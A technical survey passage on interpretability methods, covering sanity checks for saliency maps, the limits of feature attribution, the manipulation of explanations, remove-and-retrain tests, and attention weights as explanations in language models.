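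Plain gradients avoid the collapse because a network's weights have both signs. Methods built on gradients, such as gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, avoid it too. So does the ε-rule of relevance propagation, which gives the same result as gradient times input on ReLU networks. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SHAP don't use the modified rules. DeepLIFT separates positive and negative relevance but lets each affect the other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, it collapsed as well. A method that avoids the collapse can still be unfaithful because of other faults.

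Rectified Gradient, which Brocki and Chung used for their concept maps, failed along with guided backpropagation. The rank-one result may also help explain why Zimmermann and Loho's method, SplitLRP, failed. SplitLRP works on networks without negative weights, which is the case the theorem describes.

A common remedy is to use the ε-rule for the fully connected layers and a positive rule for the layers below them. On VGG-16, the maps then change when the top layers do, but mostly by becoming brighter or dimmer in places. The fine lines stay the same, much as in Guided Grad-CAM.

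### Why noise scores well

Many researchers use the weight test to rank methods, treating the one whose maps change most as the best. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against this. Part of their case concerns SSIM, the similarity measure that compares small windows of two maps. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

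where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a window, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.0009. With a covariance of 0.03, the factor is 0.75. With a covariance of zero, as for two unrelated patterns of noise, it is 0.01. Binder and colleagues prove that if negative covariances are excluded, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM, so a method that returned pure noise would come first in the ranking.

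Plain gradients resemble noise in deep ReLU networks. When a gradient map changes after randomisation, the change may partly reflect the new weights and partly be noise that would have differed anyway, and SSIM cannot separate the two.

### What survives when the upper layers are random

Binder and colleagues show that, in the cascading version of the weight test, much of the network's activity survives as long as the lower layers keep their learned weights. If no filter in the lower layers responds to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers receive no information about the lake, whatever their weights are. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In one experiment, the researchers kept the learned weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest. The relevance maps still marked hats, fingers and the outline of a fish, while lake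 and grass stayed unimportant.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units connect to a unit above through random weights centred on zero, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the formula derived by Binder and colleagues gives the second group's at most about a 3% chance of being larger. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers are therefore likely to dominate the map even when all the weights above those layers are random.

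Some networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, and found that the class scores before and after were strongly correlated. The explanation barely changed, which was correct because the network's output had barely changed. A method whose map changed completely in this test would be a worse explanation of the network.

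### Guided backpropagation in occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues compared the weight test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph, one after another, with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation had done worse than those three methods in the weight test.

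This is good evidence that guided backpropagation finds regions that matter to the network, but the comparison probably overstates how well it does. Blurring mainly removes edges and texture, and guided backpropagation marks edges, so it tends to select the regions that blurring alters most. Most ImageNet photographs also have one main subject, so a map that is the same for every class can do well if it marks that subject.

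Other removal tests rank the methods differently. Sixt and colleagues cite one in which researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels and retrain the network before measuring its accuracy, so that the altered images are no longer unfamiliar to it. Guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did about equally badly in that test, and both were worse than a random baseline.

### Tasks with several objects

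The result of the weight test also depends on the task the network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network should highlight that digit. A random network also passes on some of the image's structure, so its map may highlight the digit too. The two maps then agree because there is nothing else to highlight, and we learn little about the saliency method from their agreement.

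Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a correct map should differ from a copy of the image:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the added shape and another learned to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- They placed two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two came from the group of classes that determined the label. The network reached an accuracy of about 77%.

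In all three tasks, the guided backpropagation maps of trained and random networks clearly differed. When an image contained two objects, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the object that determined the label. In the image of an espresso and a baboon, the trained network's map covered only the espresso. The maps from a random network and from a network that had learned ordinary ImageNet classes, but not this task, covered both objects.

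The evidence is a set of example images without similarity scores, so it can't show how often the maps were right, but it does show that guided backpropagation can respond to training. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation, and that the test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

### Two repairs

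Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two new versions of the weight test. One reduces noise before comparing the maps. As in SmoothGrad, it averages the maps of N slightly noisy copies of the image, for both the trained and the randomised network:

similarity(average trained map, average randomised map)

They recommend averaging over 50 copies. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging made the gradient methods look considerably worse, because their maps before and after randomisation became more alike. The results for guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so by this measure noise accounts for only a small part of the difference between methods. Averaging also changes what the test evaluates,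 because it turns a plain gradient map into a SmoothGrad map.

The other version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It measures the complexity of each map and asks whether complexity rises when every weight is random. To measure it, the program sorts the attributions into bins by value and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of attributions in bin i. The test score is the relative increase, (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained. For example, suppose there are four bins. If the trained network's map has 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of the others, its entropy is 0.94. If the random network's map is spread evenly, its entropy is 1.39, an increase of 47%.

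This takes only two maps per image and avoids the problem of learned lower layers, because none remain. In this test, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. No method was best on every network and dataset. Random maps scored lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

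The histogram ignores where the pixels are. If randomisation moved all the highlighting from the dog to the sofa without changing the values, the score would be zero, the same as if the map had not changed.

Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the three tests by checking whether each gives stable results under small disturbances and different results under large ones. In each of 16 settings, at least one of the new versions scored higher than the original, but often only slightly. All scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. These numbers give little support to any precise ranking of methods.

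### What a failure and a pass can support

Binder and colleagues accept the basic argument of the 2018 paper and object only to ranking methods by their scores. The weight test is still useful as a yes-or-no check. If randomising certain layers changes the network's output substantially but leaves the map the same, the map can't explain what those layers contribute. Researchers should report the change in output along with the change in the map, because skip connections can keep both small.

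A map that fails the test may still highlight important pixels. It may mark parts of the image that the lower layers pass on, and the network may well need those parts. A failure on one network also doesn't show that the method would fail on others.

Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it, because the change may be mostly noise, and a map can respond to the weights while highlighting the wrong pixels. Hedström and colleagues note that the maps from every method they tested changed at least somewhat, so all the methods pass if any change is enough. Judging whether a map is faithful still requires interventions on the trained network, such as the deletion and insertion tests.

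The two sides of the dispute over guided backpropagation mostly address different questions. Nie et al. and Sixt et al. hold one trained network fixed and find that the map barely depends on the class or on the later layers. Yona and Greenfeld compare networks trained on different tasks, and training on a new task can change which parts of the image the early layers let through. Binder et al. use occlusion to test whether the marked regions matter, and find that they often do.

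Guided backpropagation may therefore give a reasonable picture of what the convolutional layers pass on, but it is a poor way to find out why a network answered "cat" and not "dog". A researcher can test this on a photograph containing both animals by drawing a map for each class, then covering each animal in turn and recording both class scores. If covering the cat lowers the "cat" score much more than the "dog" score, but the two maps are the same, the maps do not show a difference that the network computes.

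### Random networks as a control for newer tools

Researchers now apply the same kind of control to tools for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A second language model then describes each feature in words, and a score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the trained and random versions received similar scores. As a further control, they gave the model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell to near chance.

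In the trained models, features in later layers tended to be active on a wider range of tokens, while in the random models many responded to only one token or a few. A feature that is active only on the word "dog" is easy to describe, so it can score well even though the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders found something learned, not that they fail on trained models.

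Some newer tools do better. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in individual entries of a model's internal vectors. It looked for 175 features in random versions of three language models. None reached its threshold in two of them, and 11 did in the third. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends turning such comparisons into formal statistical tests, with the random network as the null hypothesis. It also suggests using several kinds of randomised network, including copies with only one block of layers reset, because each rules out a different explanation for a positive result.

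## What a saliency map does not say about how a model would behave

People who see a bright region on a saliency map often conclude that changing that region would change the output. A loan applicant may want to know which figure to improve, and a hospital may want to know whether a diagnosis would stay the same without the label in the corner of the X-ray. Both questions are about inputs the model has not yet received. A map can depend on the trained weights, as it should, and still lead people to the wrong answers.

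A function of one variable is enough to show this:

f(x) = 0.75x² − x

Suppose a model has one input, x, and outputs 0.75x² − x. The output is 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and −0.25 at x = 1. A complete method (one whose attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline) must therefore give x an attribution of −0.25 at x = 1. But the slope there is +0.5, so a small increase in x raises the output. Someone who wants a higher output might see the negative attribution and lower x to 0.9, which reduces the output to about −0.29. Raising x to 1.1 would have increased it to about −0.19. Lowering x gives a higher output than at x = 1 only when x falls below 1/3.

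The attribution is correct, since the output at 1 is 0.25 lower than at 0, but it doesn't describe how the output changes with small steps away from 1.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses the family axⁿ − x, which includes this function, as a simple case. Suppose n is 2, the baseline is 0 and a is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. The attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs when a lies between 0.5 and 1, which happens about 15% of the time. The signs differ more often, in 25% to 50% of cases, if the baseline is instead a spread of values that average zero and whose nth powers average between 0.5 and 1.

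### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result about methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

In the theorem, a user has to choose between two descriptions of what happens when a feature moves by up to some distance δ, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The user may follow any rule, even one that involves tossing a coin, as long as it uses only the attributions. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct choice among all models that fit the first description. Sensitivity is the same for the second description. The theorem states that

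specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption for most simple questions.

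Three models that each take a single feature show how the proof works. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about changes of up to 0.1. Each model is linear between the points in the table.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Falling | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
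| Flat | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If an attribution method satisfies linearity and completeness, the attribution for a model that depends on one feature equals the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. The model's behaviour near the input does not determine that average, so changing the function far from the input can give the attribution any chosen value. A model whose output rises with the feature near the input can therefore have the same attribution as one whose output falls, and no rule based only on the attribution can distinguish them. Models that behave identically near the input can also have very different attributions.

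An attribution of zero can also be misleading. If the rising model's output at 0 were 0 instead of −0.5, its attribution would be 0, but its slope at the input would still be 1. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure. That may be true, but the Shapley values alone can't establish it.

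### Tests on trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the networks that people actually train may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables of data (credit applications, for example) and three of them collections of small images. They asked two questions about individual features:

- **Recourse:** would raising the feature or lowering it give the higher output?
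- **Spurious features:** does the output respond strongly to this feature, or hardly at all?

To find the true answers, they moved each feature by up to 10% of its range in both directions and ran the network.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance on both questions.

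Each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, but people usually look at whole regions of a map. A region's total attribution may be more informative than a single pixel's, so these results don't rule out every use of image maps. But anyone who relies on regions would need to test them in the same way.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough change to the input, the plain gradient can separate features that affect the output from features that don't, while complete and linear methods still can't guarantee better results than chance. In a linear model, every method they tested recovers the right behaviour for changes of any size. But most networks aren't linear, and most practical questions are about larger changes.

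The direct alternative to a saliency map is to change the input and run the model again. One extra run shows the effect of a particular change, such as deleting a watermark. Testing whether any change within a range matters takes more runs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and we want to detect a response of at least 0.01 somewhere within a range of 0.05. If there is one, some response must be visible on at least a fifth of that range, so 11 random trials would find it with a probability of over 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs.

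### Networks that follow a known rule

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested saliency maps on networks whose reasoning they knew. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels that contain up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Each image is labeled by a rule, and under one simple rule the label is 1 if the large box is present. Under one complex rule, the label depends on the small box when the large box is present and on the letter otherwise. They trained one network on each of seven rules, then used images that differed in a single object to confirm that each network followed its rule.

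A map passed if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects. Under the two simple rules, most methods passed on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation did not. Adding an irrelevant object drew attribution away from the relevant one, although the network's rule did not depend on the added object. Under the five complex rules, even the best methods (Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT) only just passed on average, and they failed badly on some kinds of image. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed, so a viewer could not have inferred the rule from the map.

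Some of the expected answers are debatable. When the large box is present and the small one is missing, Kim and colleagues expect the map to highlight the large box. But the network relies partly on the small box's absence, and an absent object has no pixels to highlight.

The black background probably also helped the methods that multiply by the input, because they give black pixels no attribution. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method fell far short of the threshold on its worst kind of image, even under the simple rules.

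### Cues that nobody suspects

A saliency map would be especially useful if it exposed a shortcut that the network's owner had not thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps can do this, using networks for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For some networks, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They called a network "spurious" if adding the cue to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it did so less than 10% of the time.

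The table gives the average SSIM, the similarity measure that compares small windows of two maps, for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
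| Spurious and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it (first row), but they also highlight it, only somewhat less, when the network does not (second row). A user who saw a highlighted tag could easily conclude that the network relies on it when it does not.

The third row represents a user who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at images without one. Guided backpropagation gives similar maps for both networks, so nothing would alert this user. The other methods' maps differ more, but maps may also differ between two networks trained on the same clean images. No map of an untagged X-ray can highlight a tag. For the blurred background, all the methods did poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may reveal unknown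 cues.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues.

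Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the spurious classifiers a median rating of 4, and people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave them a 3. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject a faulty classifier. With a warning, the SmoothGrad group's median was still 3, and only the TCAV group's was as low as 2. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large 2021 study in which saliency maps helped people no more than the most similar training images did.

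Adebayo and colleagues sorted their networks using a more direct test of a suspected cue. They added the cue to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction changed. Like the map, this test requires someone to suspect the cue first, but it can distinguish a tag that influences the prediction from one that is merely visible.

### Different maps for the same prediction

Maps can change for reasons unrelated to the prediction, such as the choice of method. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, compared several methods on one classifier. On a standard set of photographs, the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM and LIME often shared less than 40% of their combined area. This disagreement doesn't prove either method wrong, since they measure different things, but a user who sees only one map would not know about it.

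The way a program encodes brightness can also matter. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, took a digit classifier whose pixels ran from 0 to 1 and built a second one whose pixels ran from −1 to 0. They adjusted only the constants in the first layer, which cancelled the shift:

new constant = old constant − w · m

where w is a unit's weights and m is the shift. The two networks give the same output for every digit, and their gradients are the same too.

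For example, suppose the first network computes 3x₁ + x₂ and the image is (0, 1), one black pixel and one white. The output is 1, and gradient times input gives (0, 1). In the new encoding the image is (−1, 0), and the second network computes 3x₁ + x₂ + 4, which is again 1. But gradient times input now gives (−3, 0), which moves all the attribution from the white pixel to the black one. Integrated Gradients gives the same two results if the baseline stays at zero. If the baseline is black in both encodings, its attributions stay at (0, 1).

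Kindermans and colleagues then used a shift that varied from pixel to pixel, chosen so that a hand-drawn cat appeared in the explanation of a digit. Integrated Gradients showed the cat with either a zero or a black baseline. The cat would not have appeared if they had shifted the baseline in the same way as the image, because the method uses only the path between the two. The example is therefore mainly a warning to check that the baseline matches how the program prepares its images.

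Small changes to the image can also alter the map. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) changed 512 photographs by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel and kept only changes that left the predicted label the same. In a photograph of a truck, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. Even after random changes of this size, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000, although the overall shape of the map stayed much the same. Integrated Gradients maps were the hardest to alter.

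Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, could produce almost any map they liked. They started with an image x and searched for an altered copy x′ that minimised

‖h(x′) − target map‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the saliency map, g is the network's output, and γ sets how strongly the search penalizes changes to that output. In one example, the attack gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat. The attack worked on all six methods tested, with 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the output typically changed by around 0.001.

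Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction but not the output. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth function reduces the bending, and they could recover the original maps this way. However, the new map describes a smoothed copy of the network rather than the one that made the prediction.

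Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the abrupt changes come from the network's sensitivity, not from a fault in the saliency methods. Each map correctly shows that sensitivity at its own input. But people usually want a statement such as "the network recognised the truck by its wheels", which should hold for two photographs that nobody can tell apart.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that the owner of a model can also manipulate its maps by retraining it. Real images are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixels. The owner can keep the outputs for real images the same and choose how the output changes in directions that lead away from them. Gradients include those directions, so an auditor who relied on gradient maps could approve a model that uses a forbidden feature.

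### Unfamiliar images in deletion tests

The deletion test measures how a network responds to a changed image, but the network may fail merely because the image is unfamiliar, as with the black squares on the MRI scans. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect. Replacing a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a constant colour cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there, and most of the original fall came from unfamiliarity.

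Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks on the result, and records their accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should fall quickly. They tested the method on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and deliberately ranked the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made this ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

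In this retraining test, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, but a version that squares the gradients before averaging them did clearly better than random.

Retraining creates a different problem, because the new network is not the one the map explains. If two features carry the same information, the original network may use only one of them. A faithful map marks that feature, but when that feature is removed, the new network can learn from the other, so accuracy stays high and the map looks unfaithful. Hooker and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy at many levels of removal, which would show a sharp drop once all the features carrying that information are gone.

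Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the removed area also affects the score. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71% after half of the pixels were removed at random, but 28% after a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. Both sets of pixels were chosen without any information about the network. Isolated missing pixels are easy to fill in from their neighbours, but a rectangle can cover a bird's whole head.

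Blurring a saliency map makes the marked areas more compact. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Yet blurring improved scores on the ROAR test in 76 of 81 comparisons, and on ROAD, a later version of that test, in 78 of 81.

ROAR can rank an unfaithful map above a faithful one. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin tosses and the correct label is x₁, but the network relies on x₂. A faithful map marks x₂. A network retrained without x₂ can still predict the label perfectly from x₁, so ROAR gives this map the worst possible score. A map that always marked x₁, whatever the network did, would get the best possible score. ROAR therefore measures how much information the marked pixels carry about the label, which matches what the network uses only if the network has learned to use that information.

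Another solution, used by Madsen and colleagues, is to mask some tokens during the original training so that the model learns to handle missing ones. Researchers can then remove tokens from the prompt and test the same model without retraining it. This requires control over the original training, so it doesn't help with a model that somebody else has already trained.

### Correlated features

Retraining can also change which feature matters most. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A stable ranking stays the same after retraining, and a complete one orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to attributions adding up to a total.

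In lending data, a person's income and debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, while another run with a different random seed produces an equally accurate model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and second for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. The only way to satisfy both requirements is to rank the two features as tied, and then the ranking is no longer complete.

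Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. They recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 trained models, which brought the rate of reversals below 1%, though it leaves some features tied. The average describes the group of models, so it is more useful to someone studying the data than to an applicant whom one model has turned down.

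Their theorem covers importance across a whole dataset, not directly a saliency map of one image. But neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a similar effect seems likely there. A map that marks a bird's beak may correctly show what one network relies on, while another, equally accurate network relies on the eye.

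## Attention weights in language models as explanations

A language model computes attention weights whenever it runs, so a program can make an attention map by saving them, without the gradients or extra runs that a saliency map usually needs. According to *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), this makes attention maps the easiest and most popular way to interpret a language model's decisions.

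To draw an attention map, a researcher chooses a layer, a head and a token. The head's weights form a table with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. The weights in each row add up to 1. The map shades each token by its weight in the chosen token's row.

The standard BERT model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a text of 122 tokens produces 144 tables of attention weights, with 17,568 rows in total. A reader looking for a row in which "her" gives a high weight to "lawyer" may well find one, whether or not the model uses it. Averaging the heads avoids having to choose among them but hides their differences.

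### Weights and value vectors

A row of an attention map shows the proportions in which a head mixes the value vectors, but not how long those vectors are. A word with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.01 adds a vector of length 0.009 to the head's output. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1 adds one about eleven times as long, yet the map shades it much more lightly.

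Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose drawing the length of the weighted vector instead:

‖α f(x)‖

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through BERT. The separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage, had very large weights but contributed little. Its weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

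In BERT, common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights showed no such pattern. An attention map therefore does not show one of the main ways the model limits the contribution of words such as "the".

Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. If two words contribute the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each vector has a length of 1, but their sum is zero. A long vector may also point in a direction that has no effect on the later layers.

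### Tracing attention back to the words

In the first layer, each position holds information about one token. Every later layer works on vectors that earlier layers have mixed, so the column labelled "cabinets" in layer 6 may carry information from the whole sentence. Skip connections also let information bypass attention, and feed-forward layers between the attention layers transform the vector at each position.

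Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular to agree with "key". They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder, recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, and compared these changes with the attention weights. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

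Their main remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the attention tables of successive layers. To allow for skip connections, it first averages each table W with the identity matrix I, which stands for a position keeping its own content:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I, and rollout = Aₙ … A₂A₁

Suppose a text consists of "not" and "good". In layer 1, the position of "good" gives 0.8 of its attention to "not" and 0.2 to itself, while the position of "not" gives 0.6 to "good" and 0.4 to itself. In layer 2, the position of "good" gives 0.1 to "not". In a map of layer 2 alone, "not" would seem hardly to matter. Rollout gives "not" a weight of 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.415, because the vector at "good" already contained much of "not" after layer 1.

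In the last layer of the verb network, rollout had a correlation of 0.71 with the effects of replacing words, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. Attention flow, a variant that treats the weights as the capacities of pipes, reached 0.70. But on a larger network trained to classify film reviews, all three correlated only weakly with gradients. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

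Attention rollout is calculated as if half of every vector came through the skip connection, and it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats its rollout scores as describing this approximation, not how the network's vectors change.

Models that write text from left to right pose another problem for rollout, because every position can attend to the first token, while the first token can attend only to itself. Suppose there are three tokens, and each position divides its attention evenly among the tokens it can attend to. After two layers, rollout for the third position gives 0.32 to the first token and 0.24 to the second, although the third position attends equally to both in each layer. With enough layers, rollout gives nearly all the weight to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and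 recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to.

Rollout also gives the same map whichever output a researcher wants to explain. Gradient-weighted versions multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the target score with respect to that weight. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) compared the two approaches on a vision transformer that classifies photographs of Mexican buildings. Adding gradients to rollout lowered the deletion area from 0.345 to 0.296 and raised the insertion area from 0.848 to 0.861, both improvements. These gains are modest, since the deletion area had a standard deviation of more than 0.15 across photographs.

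### "Attention is not Explanation"

The best-known dispute about attention maps mostly concerns recurrent networks, an older design. A recurrent network processes a text word by word, updating a vector at each word. Most of the networks in this dispute process the text in both directions, so the vector at each position carries information about the surrounding words. A single attention layer then gives each position one weight, uses the weights to average the vectors, and passes the result to a classifier. Each text has only one row of weights, so researchers don't have to choose which attention head to examine.

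Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

To test the first condition, they compared attention weights with gradients using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The averages ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across their tasks. With a simpler network, in which each position's vector depended only on its own word, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how recurrent networks mix information between positions.

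For the second condition, they kept the vectors of a trained network fixed and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative map highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both. Shuffling the weights at random changed this prediction by a median of only 0.006.

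A likely reason is that the vector at "was" had already picked up the review's negative tone. If every position held the same vector, any set of weights would give the same average. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, notably for hospital notes about patients with diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes are decisive. They also acknowledge that the attention layer might never produce the alternative weights.

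Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the decision. They did not examine how those vectors relate to the original words. In one experiment, the network gave a weight to each sentence of a document. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and ran the classifier again. This changed the decision in about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset, while zeroing the weight of a random sentence changed it in about 2% to 5%.

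The highest attention weight tends to matter more than a random one, but removing it usually doesn't change the model's decision. Redundancy in the text probably explains part of this, since several sentences may each indicate that a question is about sport.

They also removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and repeated this with an order based on gradients. In every network that mixed information between positions, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. Networks without such mixing required far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients.

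### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. An average review in one dataset has 179 tokens, so the search can adjust 179 weights and has to preserve only one output, which makes its success unsurprising.

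"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) proposed several tests with stricter controls. One replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights and retrains the network. If accuracy hardly changes, the task doesn't need attention and is unsuitable for studying it. This test ruled out two news datasets, where the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that is 1 for perfect predictions) fell by less than 0.01.

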